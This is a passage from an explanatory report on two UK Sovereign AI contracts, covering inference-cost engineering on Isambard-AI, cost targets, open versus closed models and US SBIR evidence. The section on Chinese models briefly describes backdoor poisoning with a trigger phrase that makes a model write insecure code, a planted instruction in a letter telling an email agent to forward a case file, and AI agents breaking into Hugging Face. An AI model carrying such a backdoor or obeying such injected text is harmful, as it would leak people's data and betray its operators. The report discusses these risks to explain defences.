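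The university is preparing its own inference service, which would let a wide range of users send requests to AI models on Isambard-AI. Doubleword contributed some of the research behind it. After the tests, His Majesty's Token Service may become part of that service or move to another British data centre. A permanent service would need some chips set aside for it, because officials who need a prompt answer can't wait behind a week-long research job.

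### Why each answer costs money

A language model handles a request in two stages, which Dborin calls prefill and decoding in *Behind the Stack, Ep 13*. In prefill, the chip processes all the prompt's tokens together. A 1,000-token letter gives the chip a lot of arithmetic to do at once, which suits it well. In decoding, the model produces its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. A 100-token summary therefore takes about 100 passes through the model.

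Most of the waste comes from decoding. In each pass, the chip fetches the model's parameters from memory, which takes much longer than the calculation. Suppose a department uses a 60-gigabyte model, with 30 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each. The memory on an Isambard-AI chip can deliver about 4,000 gigabytes a second, so fetching the parameters takes 15 milliseconds. The calculation for one token needs about 60 billion arithmetic operations. Finn measured the chips sustaining 583 trillion operations a second, so the calculation takes about 0.1 milliseconds, and the processor spends more than 99% of its time waiting for memory.

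At 15 milliseconds a token, one official gets about 67 tokens a second, and the summary of the letter is ready in a second and a half. That is fast enough for the official, but the department is paying for an expensive chip that is almost entirely idle. LMSYS's *Chasing the Batch-1 Floor* (2026), a technical post on serving a single request as fast as possible, likewise notes that a lone request has no others to share the overheads with.

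### How software makes the same chips do more

The chip can instead fetch the parameters once and use them for many letters, which engineers call batching. With 100 letters in the batch, each 15-millisecond fetch produces 100 tokens instead of one, and the chip's total output rises from 67 tokens a second to about 6,700. Each official still gets an answer at almost the same speed until the calculation takes as long as the fetching, which in this example happens at about 146 letters. Adding more letters after that makes officials wait longer.

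Memory usually runs out before then if the documents are long. While a model processes a letter, it computes intermediate results for every token, and it needs them again for each token of the answer. The software keeps these results in memory, called the KV cache, so that the chip doesn't have to process the whole letter again 100 times. Dborin gives the example of a chip with room for a million tokens of stored results, which could handle 1,000 requests of 1,000 tokens each at once, but only ten of 100,000 tokens. A department that wants AI to read long case files will therefore pay more per token than one that wants it to read letters.

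The stored results can also save work between requests. If every letter comes with the same 2,000 tokens of departmental guidance, the chip can process the guidance once and reuse the results. For 100,000 letters of 1,000 tokens each, that cuts the input to be processed from 300 million tokens to about 100 million. Commercial suppliers pass on part of this saving. Dborin's *What is a Megawatt Worth?* uses separate market prices for new input, input the chip has already processed, and output. According to NVIDIA's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action*, Doubleword has also compressed the stored results on Isambard-AI to a quarter of their size without losing any information.

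Rounding a model's parameters helps it fit on a patrol's laptop and also makes it run faster. A 4-bit parameter takes a quarter as long to fetch as a 16-bit one, and many chips calculate faster with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones. Doubleword used lower precision in its main test on Isambard-AI, in a way that should have avoided the usual loss of quality.

Another saving comes from using a small, fast model to draft the next few tokens and the large model to check them. The large model can check them all in one pass, as in prefill, because they have already been drafted. If it accepts the first three tokens and rejects the fourth, it keeps the three and generates the fourth itself. Suppose the small model drafts four tokens and each has an 80% chance of being right if those before it were. One pass of the large model then produces an average of 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ ≈ 3.4 tokens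 instead of one. The usual checking rules preserve the quality of the answer because the large model checks or generates every token.

Doubleword's documentation for its inference software covers drafting, and Dborin describes a version for jobs that can wait, in which a small model drafts answers while requests are still in the queue. But drafting mainly helps when the processor has spare capacity, which batching uses up, so a company can't work out its total saving by multiplying the best result for each technique.

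Many recent models leave more room for both because they have a "mixture of experts" design, which divides most of the parameters into many blocks and uses only a few blocks for each token. According to Dborin, the processor becomes the bottleneck in these models only at several thousand tokens a pass, compared with a few hundred in an ordinary model.

### The threefold gain on Isambard-AI

The Cabinet Office says Doubleword has already "tripled" efficiency on Isambard-AI. This almost certainly refers to a test that Finn describes in *Throughputmaxxing*. Doubleword ran the test with the free computing time it won from Sovereign AI in April. Finn used four of the machine's chips to run DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a Chinese open-weight mixture-of-experts model with 284 billion parameters. Each request contained 1,024 tokens of random text and required 1,024 tokens in reply. Finn sent as many requests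 at once as the memory could hold and counted the output.

| Set-up | Output tokens per second | Compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM with near-standard settings | 5,856 | 1.0 |
| Each chip handles its own requests | 12,802 | 2.2 |
| The same, with 8-bit arithmetic | 17,634 | 3.0 |

Finn started with vLLM, a free program that many organisations use for inference. It had no recommended settings for this group of four chips, so Finn adapted settings written for a different machine. Those settings split the work on every request across all four chips. Because of the way DeepSeek's models compress their stored results, each chip then had to keep a copy of the results for every request. Finn instead gave each chip its own requests, so the four could hold results for far more requests between them, and output more than doubled.

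The rest of the gain came from faster arithmetic. DeepSeek stores most of the model's parameters at 4 bits, but Isambard-AI's chips can't calculate with 4-bit numbers directly, so vLLM converts them to 16 bits by default. Finn used software from the Chinese company Ant Group to convert them to 8 bits instead, which the chips process about twice as fast. The software didn't work at first, so he fixed a bug and retuned it. DeepSeek had trained the model using 8-bit arithmetic, so the 8-bit version's answers should be at least as faithful to the original as the 16-bit version's. However, the test measured only speed, and its prompts were random text, so the replies can't be used to judge quality.

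Wraight quoted Finn as saying that the improvement "came from software alone", without new chips or extra power. That is impressive, but the starting point was easy to beat. Finn quotes a research paper in which vLLM ran about four times faster than a basic program on its default settings, and up to 11.5 times faster on settings found by a simple search. Measured on a logarithmic scale, more than two-thirds of Doubleword's improvement came from changing the settings. Finn published those settings, along with the corrected Ant Group software, so a rival could now repeat the result easily. This is good for the government, which would like several companies to be able to run the service.

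Finn's test requests also had as much output as input, whereas a letter is ten times as long as its summary, so a department summarising letters would spend relatively more on prefill and gain less from faster decoding. But real letters would give the software repeated guidance to reuse, which the test's random text did not.

The answers were also slow. With the second set-up in the table, the four chips worked on 2,752 requests at once, so each request received about 4.7 tokens a second and a full reply took more than three and a half minutes. LMSYS's baseline was 288 tokens a second for a single request, on four newer chips with a different model. The delay matters little for summaries that only have to be ready by morning. But an official drafting an urgent reply would want the chips to handle fewer requests at once, and each token would then cost more.

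Finn's measurements give some idea of how much further the cost could fall. At the end of the test, each pass took about 78 milliseconds. The main calculation took 30 milliseconds but ran at only 30% of the speed the chips should allow. Communication between chips took almost 11 milliseconds when 3 should have been enough, and a series of small operations took 12.6, of which only about 2 were spent moving data. If Doubleword removed all the waste in these three areas, a pass would take about 39 milliseconds. Another 50% cut is therefore possible with the same chips and model, but only if the engineers get very close to the limits of the hardware. It would be easier to use more of the machine, for example by putting prefill and decoding on separate chips, which Finn plans to describe next.

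### A 50% cut from what?

The Cabinet Office's statement of the target gives no starting price, model or date, and the starting point makes a large difference. Suppose a million tokens cost £2 before Doubleword did any work on Isambard-AI. Tripling the output of the same chips would reduce that to 67p, and a further 50% cut would reduce it to 33p. If the 50% cut is measured from the original £2 instead, the target is £1, which Doubleword has already beaten, at least in Finn's test.

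A further cut to 33p is the more natural reading, because the Cabinet Office says the new work "builds on" the earlier gain. But a cut to £1 could still be meaningful. Finn tested one model on artificial requests. Halving the original cost for several models on real government work, where people expect prompt answers, could be harder than tripling output under ideal conditions.

Nvidia made the question more confusing in June 2026, when it wrote that Doubleword provided inference at 90% to 95% "lower costs" than other leading providers, which could refer to what they charged or what they spent. Hazell (2026) repeated the figure in *UK Sovereign AI* while working for the supercomputing centre that runs Isambard-AI. If the other providers' figure was £2, Doubleword's was already 10p to 20p, and halving it would make it 5p to 10p. Nvidia doesn't identify the providers, the models or the kind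 of work, and it has an interest in the result because it sells the chips. In the same article, Nvidia wrote that Doubleword loads models 70 times faster, which saves money if officials keep switching between models but not if the model is already running.

Officials could settle the matter with one page in the contract listing the models, a fixed set of real tasks, the longest acceptable wait, and the cost on the first day. That cost should include the hours when the machine is on but idle.

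Idle hours can cancel out the savings from better engineering. At £225 million for 5,448 chips, Isambard-AI cost about £41,000 a chip, or £165,000 for the four that Finn used. Spread over an assumed life of five years, that is £3.77 an hour, before electricity and staff. Running constantly at full capacity, Finn's final set-up would produce about 63 million output tokens an hour, at 6p per million. His original set-up would cost 18p per million if run the same way. But if officials used the final set-up only during a 40-hour working week, its cost would rise to 25p per million, more than that of the original set-up running constantly.

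Dborin acknowledges this problem in his calculation of what a megawatt of AI computing can earn. He found that racks of Nvidia's newer chips could typically bring in three to ten times their rental cost if they served open models at market prices. The calculation assumes even demand throughout the year, and he writes that selling all the tokens is harder than producing them. The government has an advantage here because plenty of its work can wait until night, such as sorting consultation responses or searching old records. Doubleword's experience with jobs that can wait may be more useful to the government than its faster computation.

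### Prices that are falling anyway

In September 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. The pace varies widely by task. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test, for example, cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and four hundredths of a cent less than 18 months later, a 750-fold fall. At 13-fold a year, costs would fall about 47-fold over the 18 months of Doubleword's contract (13^1.5 ≈ 47), so a job that cost £2 at the start would cost about 4p at the end. A 50% cut over the same period would be much smaller, equivalent to a fall of about 1.6-fold a year.

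The two figures measure different things, though. Epoch AI holds the quality of the result constant and lets everything else change. Suppose only a large model can summarise a complicated pension complaint well enough in December 2026, but a much smaller one can do it by June 2028. The department could switch to the small model, and the cost of a good summary would fall sharply even if the large model's tokens were no cheaper. New chips and more competition between suppliers also count towards Epoch AI's figure. Doubleword's target appears to be about getting more tokens from a given model on a given machine.

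Much of the benefit should therefore come from replacing models promptly. Doubleword can download a better small model the day it appears and run it on Isambard-AI with the same software savings, so the savings from better models and better software multiply. The government can't get the part of the fall in costs that comes from new chips, because Isambard-AI's chips are fixed and, unlike newer ones, can't calculate with 4-bit numbers directly. If Doubleword spent 18 months only perfecting its software for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it could meet its target and still be far more expensive than the market for the same quality of work.

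### Comparing open and closed models on government work

The planned comparison between open and closed models could help the government more than the cheaper tokens, because departments would no longer have to rely on public benchmarks that don't resemble their work.

Cost per token matters little for some of these tasks. A letter and its summary come to 1,100 tokens, which cost about 0.22p at £2 per million tokens and 0.04p at 33p, so the cheaper service saves less than a fifth of a penny a letter. If it also gets three more summaries in every hundred wrong, and an official paid £20 an hour needs five minutes to correct each one, the mistakes add 5p to the average cost of a letter. That is more than 25 times the saving, so the department should use the better model.

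The result is different for an AI agent that uses 5 million tokens to check a large planning file. This costs £10 at £2 per million tokens and £1.67 at 33p. The saving would pay for 25 minutes of the same official's time, which may be enough to check the work thoroughly. So the comparison should report the cost of an acceptable result, including the cost of correcting mistakes, separately for each kind of task.

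Energy use will be harder to compare than performance, cost or speed, because officials can measure it in Bristol but will have to rely on what the owner discloses for a data centre in Virginia. If each chip in Finn's test drew about 550 watts, a million output tokens took about 35 watt-hours of electricity, roughly what a kettle uses in 40 seconds. That estimate leaves out cooling, which officials can include when they measure in Bristol.

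Doubleword also has an interest in the result, because it sells a service for running open models, not closed ones. An independent team could choose the tasks and mark the answers without knowing which model wrote them. It should also look for tasks where an open model is worse but good enough. Olson describes Britain's aim as AI that a bank or an oil company could use if an American model "gets taken away", and a backup can be useful even if it performs worse than the model it replaces.

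### Chinese models on British computers

Ministers have promised "leading open-weight AI models" but have not published a list of them. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese and are a few months behind the best closed ones. DeepSeek released its V4 models in April 2026 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change them, including for profit. In *Someone just pressed the off switch on the future*, joeward1995 argues that Britain should "swallow the ego" and build on such models, though the writer's own company, Locai, sells British AI.

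Doubleword has used DeepSeek-V4-Flash on Isambard-AI, which makes it a likely candidate for the service. The company also runs Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, an American open-weight model with 120 billion parameters, so the service needn't depend on a Chinese model. Hazell reports that Oliver Ilott, then the science department's senior official for AI, told London Tech Week in June that he wanted Britain to be the easiest country in which to deploy foreign models.

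Running a Chinese model on a British computer gives the government control over its data and its access to the model. If an official pasted a letter into DeepSeek's website, the company would receive it, but it wouldn't receive a letter sent to a copy of the model in Bristol, because the weights are only a file of numbers and can't send anything by themselves. DeepSeek also couldn't withdraw or change that copy, so officials who test the model in March can be sure the same one is still running in June.

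Who runs the computer also matters. According to the House of Lords Library, the CLOUD Act of 2018 gives the US government power over data that American companies hold in Britain. The University of Bristol is not an American company, but if His Majesty's Token Service later moved to a British data centre owned by one, the letters that officials had avoided sending to China would come within the US government's reach.

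Hosting a model in Britain doesn't remove anything harmful it learned in training. Someone who controls part of the training data can teach a model to misbehave when it meets a particular phrase. The model might, for example, write sound computer code but leave a security hole whenever a request mentions the tax system. Ordinary tests are unlikely to find this, because the testers don't know the phrase. The AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, studied this kind of attack, partly using Isambard-AI. The University of Bristol reports that a few hundred documents were enough to compromise a model, far fewer than the researchers expected.

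That is not evidence that DeepSeek or any other Chinese developer has done such a thing. It also means an attacker needn't work for the developer. Companies everywhere train models on text from the public web, where anyone can plant a few hundred documents, so American and European models are exposed too. But a developer under pressure from its own government has better opportunities than an outsider, and can do more than plant documents.

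A slant in the answers is easier to find. Chinese models often repeat their government's position on subjects such as Taiwan, and downloaded copies do too. This would not affect a summary of complaints about potholes, but the Foreign Office should check such a model for slant before using it to summarise letters about Hong Kong. Doubleword could reduce the slant with further training, though officials would then have to test the model again.

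The software around the model needs its own checks. Finn started his test with an option that allows code supplied with a model to run on the machine. This option is common and convenient, and it posed little risk with random text. On a government service, it would let a model's publisher run a program next to people's letters, unless engineers had read the code first. The Ant Group software carries the same risk. Both can be inspected, unlike a closed supplier's systems, but engineers would still have to do that work.

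The danger grows when a model can act. A model that only writes summaries can mislead an official, but an agent with access to email can also send files to outsiders. It could do so because of something hidden in its training, or because a letter it is reading contains the words "forward this case file to the following address". Such a letter can also work on an agent built on an American model. Wherever the model came from, departments can limit the damage by blocking the agent's connections to the outside world and requiring a person to approve each message.

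Refusing all Chinese models would also have drawbacks. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #7* reports that when Hugging Face's engineers tried to analyse the attack with leading American models, the safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish the engineers from attackers. The engineers used a Chinese open-weight model on their own machines instead. A British department might face the same problem, and would be better off having tested a model and checked its code beforehand.

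## Later rounds and the prospects of wider use

Both December contracts are small and pay for trials. In announcing them, the Cabinet Office also mentioned £298 billion of spending on the armed forces over the next four years, a figure that EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards First Sovereign AI Contracts Worth £5.1 Million* (2026) traces to the government's Defence Investment Plan. That spending averages about £8.5 million an hour, or the value of Arondite's contract every 22 minutes.

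Much of that money goes on pay, ships and aircraft, so other software contracts are a fairer comparison. In December 2025 the Ministry of Defence awarded Palantir, an American data analysis company, a contract worth about £240 million, 77 times as much as Arondite's. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, a brief from a Washington think tank, describes a £900 million framework under which 26 suppliers provide AI to help the army make decisions. Half of the suppliers are small or medium-sized British companies. If the army spent the full amount and divided it equally, each supplier would receive about £35 million.

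Still, £3.1 million matters to a company of 80 people. It would fund 31 engineers for a year if each cost £100,000 in pay and overheads.

The two awards leave £174.9 million in the procurement scheme. The government expects most contracts to be worth between £1 million and £3 million, and the remaining money would fund about 175 at the lower figure or 58 at the higher. According to EconoTimes, the 2026 Budget added £80 million to the scheme's original £100 million. The increase therefore came before the scheme had announced any winners.

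### Reception and the rounds to come

Most of the early comment on the awards came from people with a stake in them. Narayan said the government was "putting our money where our mouth is", although most of the scheme's money has not yet gone to anyone. Wraight quoted Will Blyth of Arondite as saying that Britain and its allies must "out-pace and out-adapt" the threats they face. EconoTimes quoted only Narayan and Doubleword's chief executive.

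The more useful criticism came before the awards. In July the Commons science committee asked ministers to decide which capabilities Britain must own, and two small research contracts don't settle that question. According to CSIS, the Commons Defence Committee found in 2025 that the Ministry of Defence was short of AI staff and that AI expertise had little influence on what it bought. When the scheme opened in August, Salvador warned that its larger economic benefit would depend on whether the trials led to reliable services and products that companies could sell.

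The next round was due to open on 7 December. If officials kept to the August timetable and again take about nine weeks to decide, they will name the winners from the 1 December deadline around 1 February 2027, which is also the next deadline. A company whose December bid fails may hear too late to submit a better one by then. Winners from the February deadline would be named in early April.

Some of those winners may be for the NHS and AI agents problems, which had no winners in December. The assessors may have rejected the October bids or may still be choosing among them.

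Both problems make it hard to say who would buy the product after a trial. The health technology publication HTN's article *First procurement competitions launch for £100m sovereign AI scheme* describes the scheme as one for "demonstrator-stage" products. In the NHS, individual hospitals would have to buy the finished software, but they aren't paying for the demonstrator. With AI agents, almost any organisation could use a good method for judging risk, but none is an obvious first customer. The National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations but doesn't buy their software for them.

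### From a successful trial to a funded order

Salvador pointed out that winning a contract does not guarantee that the government will deploy the technology. Sovereign AI pays for the trial, but the navy, the army or a civilian department would normally have to pay for wider use out of its own budget.

The timing of budgets alone can cause trouble. Suppose Sovereign Harness passes its tests in May, but the army has already allocated its money for the year and can't place an order until the following April. If each of Arondite's 80 employees costs £8,000 a month, the company needs about £7 million for those 11 months, more than twice the value of its Sovereign AI contract. Arondite can draw on the navy's order and $30 million of new investment, but a ten-person company with one successful trial and no other customers might not survive the wait.

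Doubleword's difficulty is more likely to be price. Sovereign AI is paying for officials to try the service for 18 months. After that, either the Cabinet Office must pay for everyone or each department must pay for itself. A department that has already bought a year's licences for an American assistant saves nothing by switching halfway through. Heavy use of a free service is therefore poor evidence that departments would pay for it. Doubleword could get better evidence by showing officials what each job would have cost and asking their finance teams whether they would approve the spending.

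A wider military order also needs wider approval, because a model that one unit has tested on one network still needs evidence for other tasks and for networks at other classification levels. CSIS cites a 2025 finding by the European Defence Agency that military AI needs updates too often for the full approval process to be repeated each time. It recommends a faster route for routine changes, such as retraining a model on fresh data for the same job, and full checks for changes to a model's architecture, area of use or risks.

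This would help Arondite less than it appears, because a new supplier's model will often have a different architecture. The ministry would need a third category for new models that perform existing tasks.

The order might also require a new competition, unless the ministry can justify an exemption. The ministry used to take an average of 6.5 years to award a contract worth more than £20 million. Since April 2026 it has had a three-month fast track for software, AI and products that are ready to buy. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the old average covers all large contracts, including those for complicated equipment. But three months is short enough for a small company to plan around. In March 2026 the government also directed departments to give priority to British AI suppliers, which should help both winners.

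They would still be selling to a ministry whose ten largest suppliers receive 39% of its procurement budget. Arondite might find it easier to supply its software through one of those companies than to win a large order directly, but it would then have to share the profit and might lose contact with the people using Cobalt.

Faster procurement won't help if the ministry doesn't know what it is buying. CSIS reports that the ministry's standard contract conditions for intellectual property and technical data were developed around patents, designs and documents, and don't properly cover training data, model weights or the settings that make a system work. It recommends that suppliers with contracts above a certain size disclose which models and outside components they use, and in which countries the computing takes place. Arondite would have to update this disclosure for Sovereign Harness throughout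 the contract, whenever a unit changed its model.

The ministry also has to pay for maintenance. Contracts often treat monitoring and retraining as an optional extra, and according to the brief, monitoring without funding slips "from obligation to goodwill". If the army pays £20 million for a system and upkeep costs a fifth of that each year, it will spend another £20 million within five years. An official who budgets only for the purchase may have to choose between cancelling the system and letting it deteriorate.

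The government has also used an advance market commitment to support young companies. Under such a commitment, a buyer promises to buy a product before it is ready, usually on condition that it meets an agreed standard. EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards £146.8 Million AI Hardware Contracts to Three Firms* (2026) reported on 7 December that Fractile, OLIX and Lumai had won £146.8 million in this way. The three companies already know that their machines, if they work, are to go into the AI Research Resource. Their contracts are worth almost 29 times as much as the two Sovereign AI awards.

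Ministers could make a similar promise on a smaller scale. The Cabinet Office might agree to buy a fixed amount of work from Doubleword if the company halves its costs and its models pass an independent test. That would have been easiest to arrange at the start, since government guidance allows one competition to cover both research and the later purchase. But officials would be committing money to a product they hadn't seen, and a much cheaper one might appear within a year.

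### Evidence from the US Air Force

Streeting welcomed the awards, saying the government had a record of investing early in companies "who go on to become global players". Some do, but a few successes can't show that the government's money was the reason. Finding that out would require comparing the winners with similar companies that didn't win.

Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024), in *Opening up Military Innovation*, made this comparison for the US Air Force's part of the Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR), which has funded small American firms since 1982. Traditionally, the Air Force specified what it wanted in great detail, such as a coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. In 2018, the Air Force added "Open" competitions, in which firms could propose anything they thought it might need, and kept the "Conventional" ones.

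Three evaluators scored each proposal independently, and awards went down the ranking until the budget ran out. If there were money for 20 awards, the firm in 20th place would win and the firm in 21st would lose, although the evaluators thought them almost equally good. If firms just above the line later do much better than firms just below it, the award is probably the reason. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. Comparing all winners with all losers might only show that the evaluators could recognise a good firm.

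The main analysis covers 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award before. Howell and colleagues followed them until January 2023. Leaving out the adjustments for rank, score and competition, their equation is

Y = β₁ × Award + β₂ × Award × Open

where Y is 1 if the firm later won a defence contract outside the programme and 0 if it didn't. "Award" is 1 for a winner, and "Open" is 1 for an Open competition. The effect of a Conventional award is therefore β₁, which came out at −8.6 percentage points, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The effect of an Open award is β₁ + β₂, or −8.6 + 20.0 = 11.4 points.

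| Later outcome | Average for all firms | Effect of an Open award | Effect of a Conventional award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence contract outside the programme | 16.6% | +11.4 points | No clear effect |
| Venture capital investment | 9.2% | About +12 points | No clear effect |
| Any patent | 11.2% | +8.9 points | Negative, on weak evidence |
| Highly original patent | 3.6% | +7 points | No clear effect |
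| At least two more SBIR awards | 3.1% | No clear effect | About +9 points, on weak evidence |

These are large effects for an award of about $50,000 (£38,000), which paid for three months' work and a report. Conventional awards were three times as large, but their only measurable benefit was making firms more likely to win further SBIR awards. Howell and colleagues advise caution about the exact size of the effect on defence contracts, because the range of plausible values is wide. Rathje works for the Air Force, so he has an interest in the result, but the pattern held in many alternative versions of the analysis.

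Open competitions attracted younger firms and more firms from places like Silicon Valley, so the difference might be due to the firms rather than the rules. To check, Howell and colleagues looked at 507 firms that had applied to a Conventional competition and later to an Open one. Among these firms, winning an Open award still raised the chance of a later defence contract by about 15 percentage points. Conventional competitions with broader topics also led to more and better patents than those with narrow topics.

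Their explanation is that a firm often knows of a use for its technology that the military hasn't thought of. An award gives the firm a chance to find a unit that wants the technology, and the firm can then show investors that a very large customer is interested. Anduril, now a major American defence company, won its first government contract through an Open competition in 2019 and had at least $756 million of military contracts by the end of 2023. But private investors were already backing Anduril, and it might have succeeded without the contract.

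Winners of a first SBIR award can apply for a second, worth $300,000 to $2 million, to build a prototype over one or two years. Howell and colleagues found that winning the second award had no effect, which matters as much for Britain as the more encouraging findings. The larger awards may still be useful, because the hope of getting one may help attract investors after the first. But the finding suggests that the early test of whether anyone wants the product was more valuable than the larger award that followed.

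The programme also supported firms that critics call "SBIR mills", which win repeated awards and sell little to anyone else. In 2019, about three-quarters of the Defense Department's SBIR winners had won an award in the previous three years. At the Department of Energy the share was about half, and an earlier study by Howell found strong benefits from that department's awards, mainly for newcomers. The Department of Energy's topics were also broader, covering an area such as solar technology instead of a single device.

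### How far the American results apply to Britain

Like the American SBIR programme, the procurement scheme reserves contracts for small companies, puts them in contact with a possible customer and promises no purchase afterwards. Under SBIR, a firm needs a separate contract before the military can use what it developed, and Arondite and Doubleword will probably need one too.

The British scheme is somewhere between the two American kinds in its openness. The armed forces asked for AI that works at the front line, which leaves a company far more freedom than a request for a new paint. But judging by the American evidence, officials probably made a mistake when they narrowed the scheme to four set problems. The government could reserve part of the remaining money for proposals that no department has requested, provided the company finds a public body willing to try the product. Britain has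 some experience of this. Howell and colleagues list the Ministry of Defence's Open Call for Innovation among the programmes that resemble the Air Force's.

AI may suit an open approach particularly well. *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*, the same researchers' summary of the Air Force study in Microeconomic Insights, suggests that openness works best for technologies that are modular, easy for new firms to enter and useful to civilians. Doubleword's software fits that description. In the full study, the advantage of Open over Conventional awards was also larger among firms outside the aerospace and defence industry.

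The British contracts, however, look more like the second American award, which had no measured effect. Doubleword's is worth £2 million and lasts 18 months. The remaining money would fund about 700 contracts at the scheme's minimum of £250,000. Officials could then offer larger contracts to companies whose users wanted more. Some projects can't start that small, and assessing 700 companies would take a huge amount of work, but £20 million would fund 80 such contracts, enough to test whether small awards work as well in Britain.

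American companies can hope to win larger follow-on contracts than British ones. The Pentagon is the world's largest single investor in research and development, so an American firm that impresses one Air Force unit may go on to win work worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Howell and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may depend on demand of that size. Britain's armed forces buy much less, so sales to allies and private customers matter more to both December winners.

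Britain could also end up with mills, companies that live on government contracts. A ten-person company that costs £80,000 a month to run, or £960,000 a year, could survive on one £1 million contract a year with no other customers. Officials would probably find such a company easy to work with, because it would know the forms and the assessors. To guard against this, they could ask every returning applicant who had bought the product from its last project, and treat "nobody" as a reason to refuse.

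Economists have studied Britain's own earlier programme much less. The Small Business Research Initiative, modelled on SBIR, began in 2001, and the government now calls it Contracts for Innovation. David Connell, who reviewed it for ministers in 2017, recommended a central fund so that the programme would depend less on what individual departments chose to spend. Sovereign AI's £180 million provides such a fund for AI research, but not for the orders that come afterwards.

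Ministers and companies also hope that a government contract will act as a seal of approval. The evidence for this is mixed. Howell and colleagues cite a 2022 study of European research grants, by Santoleri and others, which found strong effects on investment and patents but attributed them to the money, not the prestige of winning. The American Open awards were too small for the money alone to explain much. Those firms seem to have benefited from doing the work to show that the military could use their product, which an announcement alone cannot show.

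The government could easily claim too much credit for Arondite's progress. In the American study, a later defence contract and later private investment count as signs of success. Arondite has a navy order and private investment, but Sovereign AI can't take credit for either, because the navy placed its order before the award and the investors probably made their decision before it too. A fairer measure would be whether the forces order the two new capabilities, and whether they would have paid for that work anyway.

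To evaluate the scheme as a whole, officials could copy the Air Force study by comparing companies that narrowly won with those that narrowly lost. The numbers will be small. With 70 winners and 70 near-misses, and a 17% chance that a company wins a later public contract without help, luck alone could produce a difference of about 12 points in either direction, so an effect as large as the American one could go unnoticed. The comparison would still be better than a list of success stories, and it would cost very little if officials kept every bidder's scores from the start. The Air Force lost several years of its scores when records were accidentally destroyed in 2016.
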